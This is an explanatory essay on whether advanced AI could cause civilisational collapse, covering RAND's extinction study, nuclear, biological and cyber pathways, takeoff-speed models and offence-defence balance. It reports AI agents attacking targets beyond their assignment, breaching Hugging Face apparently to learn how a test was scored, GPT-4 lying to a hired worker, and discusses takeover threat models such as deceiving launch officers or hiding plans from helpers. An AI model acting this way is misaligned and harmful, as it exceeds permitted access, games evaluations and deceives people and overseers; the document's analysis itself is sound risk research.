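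Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, complains that hardly anyone has estimated how hard these technologies would be for AIs to build. It wants researchers to define one technology precisely, specify how many AIs are available and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. Such analysis can succeed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, though Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make its point. It knows of only one public analysis of the kind it wants, in which Damon Binder found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its solar power within weeks. Nobody seems to have done the same for nanotechnology, so there is little basis for claiming that an AI would need two years rather than 50.

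### RAND's test of extinction

RAND took a more concrete approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in *Scientific American* that they were looking for extinction, and that societal collapse "was not enough for us".

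| Threat | RAND's finding on extinction | Could it devastate civilisation without causing extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible route, even with all 12,000 or so warheads | Yes, and quickly |
| Pathogens | Possible, but an AI would also have to reach isolated survivors | Yes, within months or years |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear | Yes, but probably slowly |

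The team concluded that nuclear weapons could not kill everyone through explosions, fallout and the cold that would follow, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable either, but much more powerful greenhouse gases could if someone produced enough of them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's caveat that the threats might work better in combination, and that a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

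According to RAND, an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things: extinction as a goal, control over key physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain its machines had died. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to.

A collapse requires less than extinction does. An accident or a war could cause one without anybody aiming at extinction. An AI would need to survive the collapse only if it had to keep attacking to stop people from rebuilding. If a pandemic killed 99 per cent of humanity and left 80 million people alive, RAND would count it as a failed attempt at extinction, but the loss would be more than six times Bostrom's threshold for devastation. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore not evidence that a collapse is unlikely.

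The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the bar for extinction is also lower. It says that an AI that took control could kill the remaining people later, and that taking control may require few deaths. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, only about 0.01 per cent of the population. But a German army was already advancing through the country and could occupy it. An AI would need some equivalent of that army before a threat could have the same effect. The group is more convincing when it says that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know.

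### Nuclear war with existing weapons

Nuclear weapons already exist, and a full exchange could pass Bostrom's threshold, so the missing step is getting somebody to use them.

RAND considered three ways AI might do this. A government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions. An AI could deceive the people authorised to launch, with political disinformation or false technical data. Or it could gain control of the weapons systems without permission. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that RAND treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, even though RAND does not expect either to cause extinction.

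Deceiving the people who can launch the weapons may be easier for an AI than taking control of the weapons itself, because those people already have the authority to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A capable AI could make the false evidence more convincing and time it for a crisis. It would still have to falsify evidence from several independent sources, such as satellites, radar and human intelligence, and then convince officials who know about earlier false alarms.

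Giving an AI a formal role in these decisions would create a different danger. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes a war game in which five AI models ran imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts at times, and in rare cases models chose nuclear strikes. The study is a reason not to put such models in charge, but it can't show how they would affect a real crisis, in which generals and politicians would question their advice. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no way to check whether either country keeps to it.

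An AI that caused a nuclear war might also destroy itself, since the war would probably wreck many of the power stations and data centres it ran on. An AI with long-term plans would therefore have a strong reason to avoid one. But this would not protect anybody from an AI that caused a war by mistake, or from a human who used an AI to start one and didn't care what came afterwards.

### What AI adds in biology

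*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI can replace practical skill. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to handling viruses. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

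The volunteers with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further even when they failed, but none of the differences in success rates was statistically significant. A combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. Because so few people finished the whole sequence, a trial this size would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

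The result and Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons both support the view that a novice needs more than good instructions. However, the trial used AI models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. It also did not test teams that already have trained scientists and a laboratory, which may gain the most from AI.

Anthropic looked at such teams in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Although Anthropic was assessing its own product, it had a commercial reason to play down the danger, so its admission about well-resourced groups deserves to be taken seriously.

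An AI can also direct physical experiments through an automated laboratory. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical reactions, which an automated laboratory carried out. By learning from the results of each round, the model cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40 per cent. This is impressive, but the problem was well defined and easy to measure, people prepared the materials and loaded the machines, and the laboratory's owners knew what the work was for.

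### What AI can do to computer networks

Hacking has few physical bottlenecks, so an AI can try an attack, see the result and try again within minutes. It is also the field where evidence has gone out of date fastest. In January 2026, participants at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and governments still relied mostly on familiar methods, because these worked.

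Three months later the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

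These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests show that an AI can plan and carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network by itself, but not that it could disable a well-defended power grid, let alone prevent engineers from operating the switches by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

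AISI later tested what a model might attack without being asked. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the result is a better guide to what the underlying model may do than to what customers would see.

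Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to the research organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July. No deaths or failures of essential services were reported.

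The breach shows that large numbers of AI agents can already cooperate on an unauthorised attack before their developer notices. It fell far short of collapse, and the agents still relied on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeats the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems can't cause a loss of human control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out months before the breach, so its conclusion about evading oversight looks less certain, but nothing in the breach suggests that an AI could keep itself running against determined opposition.

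### Borrowed machines and hired people

An AI might not need new technology if it could use existing machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) points out that millions of drones, autonomous vehicles and other robots are already in use. Many robots of the same type could share a security flaw, so an attacker who found it might take over all of them at once. Another RAND scenario extends this to water and power control systems.

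One of the worst cases that Vermeer and colleagues describe is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of America's container traffic. This would endanger up to a million people and badly disrupt trade, but it would not cause civilisation to collapse. Most of today's robots do one job and need people to charge and repair them. A drone that sprays crops, for example, can't maintain a power station. The danger would grow if companies sold millions of general-purpose robots, particularly if these had replaced the workers who could repair the damage.

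An AI might hire, deceive or blackmail people, who are far more versatile than present-day robots. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could earn money and pay human allies to rent property and computers, so that their base would look like an ordinary business. A very modest precedent comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. With help from its testers, the model got a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs, and told the worker that it had poor eyesight.

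Using people also creates a risk of discovery. Suppose a plan needs 50 helpers and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting the authorities. The chance that none of them does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. An AI could reduce this risk by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. If that cut each helper's chance of alerting the authorities to 0.5 per cent, the plan would stay secret about 78 per cent of the time. But helpers who don't know what they are making can't easily spot or fix mistakes, and much of the laboratory skill that novices lack is in doing so. The AI would have to find the errors itself, using only what its helpers happened to report.

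## Would AI ability rise suddenly, and would that matter?

An AI far more dangerous than today's might arrive after years of visible progress, or with almost no warning. A sudden arrival is more likely if there is a capability jump, a rise in AI ability much larger than the previous trend would predict for the time elapsed. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes Good and thinks the growth he predicted is very unlikely.

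### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI that could improve its own design, and that this AI might go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements by many firms, which copy and trade with one another, so he didn't expect any single project to get far ahead of the others. He still thought that the world economy might one day double every few months or even weeks, with most of it speeding up together.

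Yudkowsky restated his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much ability an AI would gain by applying its existing ability to self-improvement, and compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. If 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next round, the reaction dies out, but if they produce 1,001, it keeps growing. He also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are just three or four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, but only humans have built cities and rockets.

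The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the argument with *Takeoff speeds* (2018), as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one and used it to change a great deal. AI companies work hard to make every system useful, whereas evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

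Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast, since world output now takes more than 20 years to double. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a commenter who appears to be Christiano imagines that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that AI output triples every year. AI would then take about four years to go from 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent, which would roughly double total output. One year later, AI output would be three times human output, and the total would have doubled again. If human output also grew a little, this would count as a slow takeoff. The commenter had also raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff to 40 or 50 per cent.

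Tom Davidson, who has modelled the transition in detail, expects about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps if you measure it millimetre by millimetre but is still very steep.

Fast takeoffs have few historical precedents. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. The beginning of farming, around 9000 BCE, may have been one, though the records are sparse. The growth after 1300 came close, but an earlier doubling rules it out.

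### Jumps in earlier technologies

World output combines thousands of technologies, so it can grow smoothly even if some of them improve suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked at technologies one at a time and measured each advance by how many years of progress at the previous rate it was worth. If the record for the longest bridge had been rising by five metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 600 metres, it would count as 120 years of progress.

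The group examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. In 20 of them, at least one advance was worth ten or more years of progress, and in 15 at least one was worth a century or more. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that clearly broke from the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises those ten, which include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the steamship *Great Eastern*.

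These counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts was looking for cases that might contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big discontinuity. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of AI Impacts' trends, so large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

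Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes the results hard to apply to AI. In a slow-moving field, a modest advance can equal a century of progress at the usual rate. AI has been improving so fast that a jump of only two years' progress, too small for AI Impacts to count, could leave safety rules badly out of date.

### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction can be turned into a simple model. Let S be the ability of AI software and R the total amount of research done on it so far, and suppose that

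S = R^r

The exponent r measures how much the software's ability improves as total research grows. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the software's ability. A lower r means the difficulty of finding good ideas rises faster.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its own ability. Each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the AI doing the research works twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore

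2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | About 16 months |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. The model allows an explosion, but at r = 1.2 it would not happen overnight, because the second doubling still takes more than five months. If nothing intervened, ability would become infinite after about four and a half years, which is impossible, so the model must break down before then.

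Progress can also be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose that software ability has been doubling every six months, and that handing the research to millions of AI copies cuts the next doubling to one month. At r = 0.7, the next five doublings would take about ten months, instead of 30 at the old pace. Progress would keep slowing after that, but software would already have become 32 times better in less than a year.

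Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past software progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, so r may be above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress this might produce. They give AI about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. These probabilities depend on the initial boost from automation, on r, and on how much better software can get before it reaches its limits. Davidson estimated those limits partly by asking people for their guesses. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that a wider range would make a really dramatic explosion more likely.

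### What could slow the feedback

Thorstad thinks such claims need far stronger evidence than anyone has offered. Rapid growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite by 2026, but it is about 8.2 billion. Research also tends to become less productive. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that bottlenecks and physical limits, which slow other kinds of research, would slow AI research too.

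Falling productivity doesn't rule out an explosion, because the number of researchers might grow faster than the difficulty of the research. The number of transistors on the best chips has increased about 33-million-fold in 50 years. If chips had been able to do their own research, and their output had grown in proportion to their transistors, an 18-fold fall in productivity would hardly have slowed them. Thorstad's best reply is that ability does not grow in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

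He mainly disputes the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but a collapse would require less than that. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but says self-improvement could credibly bring safety-relevant changes within a short time.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think progress is likely to come in "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of model development before others. As the improved parts come to need very little computation, the rest take up nearly all the computing power, and progress stalls until AI learns to improve them too.

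Computing power is the most obvious limit. An AI with many ideas for a better model would still have to test them, and the final training run accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Nobody knows to what extent cleverer researchers could make do with fewer experiments. Many past improvements also helped large training runs more than small ones, so even excellent ideas might be of little use until new chips and data centres are available. But companies have been expanding their computing for years, which gave researchers little reason to look for methods that work well without that expansion.

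Money creates another feedback loop, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers. This loop can relieve the shortage of computing power, but only as fast as people can build factories and power stations.

### The evidence from 2026

The sharpest rise in AI scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules players must work out themselves. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the same kind of supporting software.

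This is weaker evidence of a capability jump than it looks. The test was new in March, so there was no earlier trend to compare the scores with. Percentages also exaggerate changes in the middle of a scale, where a small gain in skill can turn many failures into successes. A score of 0.50 per cent means odds of about 1 to 200, and 62.7 per cent about 5 to 3. The odds of success roughly tripled every month both before and after July. Three scores can't establish a trend, but these fit very fast, steady improvement at least as well as a sudden leap.

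Broader measures have risen more evenly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and the best score on it rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives as the trend since 2024. The yearly gain almost doubled in 2024, but there has been no comparable change in 2026. But an average like this can hide a jump in one dangerous skill.

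METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In January 2026 it reported that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. Since May METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a jump beyond that point might not show up on its chart.

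The direct evidence on feedback is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company found no sustained doubling of its research pace. AI can evidently take over a lot of research work before research as a whole speeds up much, perhaps because the remaining work is the hardest or because experiments still take time.

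Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback would need to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training computers. Using Epoch AI's index, they set the condition as

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The figure of 6.5 measures how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithms and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. Each extra index point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

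They compared this with Anthropic's experience. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the condition.

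Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a lower figure would strengthen the case that the feedback was too weak during the period studied. But an average over 16 points can hide a much larger gain from the latest few, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their inputs are very uncertain, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

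### How steady progress can cause sudden harm

Danger can rise suddenly even if ability improves steadily. Many dangerous tasks involve a long series of steps, all of which have to work. AISI's simulated attack on a company network had 32 steps. Suppose that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of failing at each step, that it cannot retry, and that each new version halves this chance. Over three new versions, its chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 3 per cent to 19, 44 and then 67 per cent.

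Damage can also rise sharply once an attack passes a threshold, as it does in the models of coupled networks. An attacker only slightly more capable than the last might then do vastly more harm.

Access can spread much faster than ability grows. OpenAI had been selling similar models to programmers for months before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the chatbot had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), anyone with enough computing power can run it, and nobody can recall the copies. A theft could have the same effect without any announcement. Thousands more people could then use the model, including some who want to kill, even though the most capable AI would be no better than the day before.

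People can also discover an ability long after a model has acquired it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) raised an existing model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent by adding "Let's think step by step". More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with supporting software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. A safety test that used the first setup would have badly underestimated what the model could do with the second. Developers may also learn what their systems will do only after the systems have done it, as OpenAI did when it traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents.

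### Jumps that change little

A jump on one measure may have little effect on the world. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was so much larger than any earlier ship that nobody built a bigger one for about 40 years, but it attracted few passengers and lost a great deal of money. In 1866 it laid a telegraph cable across the Atlantic that cut the time to send a message from more than a week to minutes. That drop in time, another of AI Impacts' ten jumps, transformed trade and diplomacy because merchants and governments had an urgent use for faster news.

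The economic effects of AI can lag years behind its abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Firms have to reorganise their work, check the results and satisfy regulators. An attacker can skip much of this, so slow adoption by businesses is only weak evidence that misuse would also be slow.

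Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be narrow. AI can practise endlessly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, but it learns more slowly where feedback is scarce or ambiguous. Like programming, hacking often gives clear feedback, because an attempt to break into a computer usually either works or fails. A narrow acceleration could therefore make cyberattacks much more dangerous while leaving biological weapons nearly as hard to make as before.

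## Could defences keep pace?

An AI that made it easier to break into computers would also make it easier to find and repair the flaws that let intruders in. The argument's third premise, that a sufficiently capable AI could act faster than defences adapt, therefore depends on which side gains more. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how the cost of doing damage compares with the cost of preventing or limiting it. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance favours the defender.

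### How the balance can reverse

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that whether a technology favours attack or defence can change as both sides invest more, even if neither outspends the other. For example, a wall along half of a border is nearly useless because an army can go round it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful.

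They apply the same reasoning to software flaws that its makers don't yet know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, an attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two search independently, the average number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

S = A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
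|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

The attacker gains at first, because an attacker and a defender who both search at random seldom find the same flaws. Later the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker to use. AI tools that speed up both searches could therefore make software less safe for a while and then much safer.

In the model, programmers add no new flaws during the search, and flaws don't get harder to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions. If both sides used similar AI tools, the flaws they found would probably overlap more, which would help the defender. But the defender's advantage lasts only if people find flaws faster than programmers write new ones.

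An average can also mislead when an attacker needs only one flaw. If each side independently finds 99 of a system's 100 flaws, the attacker knows, on average, fewer than one flaw that the defender missed, but has a 99 per cent chance of knowing the one that remains. Most serious break-ins require several steps, and a well-designed network limits what an intruder can do with one flaw. Even so, finding nearly all the flaws may not be enough to protect the controls of a power grid.

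Missile defence probably never reaches the stage where more spending helps the defender. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target and the defender fires one at each missile, two out of ten missiles get through on average, and 20 out of 100. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. An attacker needs to start only one outbreak, whereas the defender has to protect people everywhere. The defender can still succeed without protecting everyone, because an outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

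### When a vaccine takes 100 days

A defence that would eventually work may still arrive too late. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when health authorities notice a new disease, and the number of cases doubles every three days. If nothing slows it, 20 doublings take 60 days and produce

1,000 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 billion cases

CEPI, which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine with full trial results was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and a year later only a little over half of the world's people had received a dose. A disease spreading at the assumed rate would infect everyone by about day 69.

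Real outbreaks slow down earlier. People who recover usually have some immunity, but this would make little difference at first, because a billion cases is only about an eighth of humanity. Overlapping contacts matter sooner, because a virus can run out of new people to infect in one household or town while most of the world is still uninfected. People also avoid one another when their neighbours fall ill, and governments close schools and restrict travel. These responses come later if people can spread the disease for a long time before they feel ill.

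Defenders can gain the time needed to produce a vaccine. If protective equipment, clean air and isolation lengthened the doubling time from three days to ten, 1,000 cases would become about a million by day 100. Detecting the outbreak at ten cases instead of 1,000 would gain almost 20 days at the original growth rate. With both improvements, there would be only about 10,000 cases when the vaccine was ready. People can also make and stockpile masks and air filters before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

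### If defenders have AI too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks stories of AI catastrophe neglect such defences. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others (April 2025), a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the leading AI gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-best should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

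He guesses that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, instant testing threefold and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold cut. Each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would not spread easily.

That depends on nearly everyone adopting the measures. If they applied to 80 per cent of contacts and the rest stayed as they are now, the overall reduction would be

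1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/18) ≈ 4

Measles would then still spread quickly, but a disease that each infected person would normally pass to three others would die out. Partial adoption could therefore stop many dangerous diseases, but not the most contagious ones.

Buterin doesn't expect people to come through a biological war with an AI unharmed, but he thinks a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Deterrence would offer little protection against a cult that wanted to die or an AI that overestimated its chances. Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about software than most security experts. He expects developers eventually to use AI to find the flaws in essential programs before releasing them, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

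His case holds only if the attacking AI does not control all the local forces that provide physical security, cannot hack every defence at once, and does not persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo answered Vitalik Buterin in a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He imagined that the leading AI companies would buy, join or crush their competitors, so the AIs building everyone's defences would all be working towards the same hostile goals. He added that a country whose power grid could withstand hacking would still have to defeat an army of robots. Lukas Finnveden argued that even AIs with separate origins might all turn out to be hostile and agree to share the gains. Tom Davidson replied that any one of them could report the others to humans, who could offer it a deal backed by law.

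Much of this dispute is about how far ahead the leading AI would be. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead of the others, so he wants powerful AI to be widely available. That would give more defenders the tools they need, but it would also let more people misuse them.

### Machine speed and institutional speed

Even excellent defences have to be paid for and installed. Nielsen fears that a superintelligent AI could discover threats far faster than people do now, while institutions would still be slow to put society-wide defences in place. He compares the problem to fire. Anyone can start one with a match, but protecting against fires cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, about 1.7 per cent of GDP. The money goes on safer materials, alarms, inspections and fire services, because nobody can make matches safe. He thinks training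 AI models to refuse dangerous requests is like trying to make safe matches. Researchers spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology.

The fire comparison is partly encouraging. A sprinkler works whether the fire started with a candle or a faulty heater, so engineers don't have to predict how each fire will start. But cities developed their fire codes over generations, often after terrible fires, and no city fire could spread across the world.

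Nielsen relays an observation that high-containment laboratory space costs at most a few times as much as San Francisco property, with both very roughly $1,000 per square foot. He suggests that if biological disasters became common or severe enough, people might have the reason and the means to secure ordinary buildings. A rich society might therefore be able to afford this, but the comparison doesn't show that builders could do it within months.

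The strongest reply to Nielsen is that the attacker has to deal with slow institutions too. The attacker must still obtain equipment and materials, often from companies that can check their customers. The sceptics Nielsen takes most seriously would screen orders for synthetic DNA, control laboratory equipment and use AI to help the police and intelligence agencies. These measures slow down the attack as a whole, though not the discovery behind it.

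*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses the term "dominant recipes for ruin" for discoveries that would be extremely difficult to defend against under any conditions. The only protection might be to avoid the research that leads to them. Nobody knows whether any exist.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect institutions to have more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Because experts disagree about which dangers are real, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning policies that limit damage and speed up recovery across many possible futures. For example, they would put the main defences against fraudulent emails in email services and web browsers, because a request to an AI for a persuasive message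 doesn't show whether the message is for marketing or fraud. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

However, criminals may adopt AI much faster than businesses. Resilience also can't help people who die before recovery begins, and companies tend to spend too little on it, as Manheim argues. But backup systems, clean air and well-rehearsed repairs would be useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly, so the case for them doesn't depend on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

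### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 defenders got an unusual head start. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, was also very good at finding unknown flaws in real software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and on 7 April launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software so they could search their own code first.

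According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The Cloud Security Alliance says the programme later added about 150 organisations.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Few fixes were to be expected by then, because many of the reports were recent and developers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

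The backlog remained about three months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which Anthropic had reported about 2,500 to maintainers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, so maintainers had fixed between 8 and 17 per cent of the findings they had received. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

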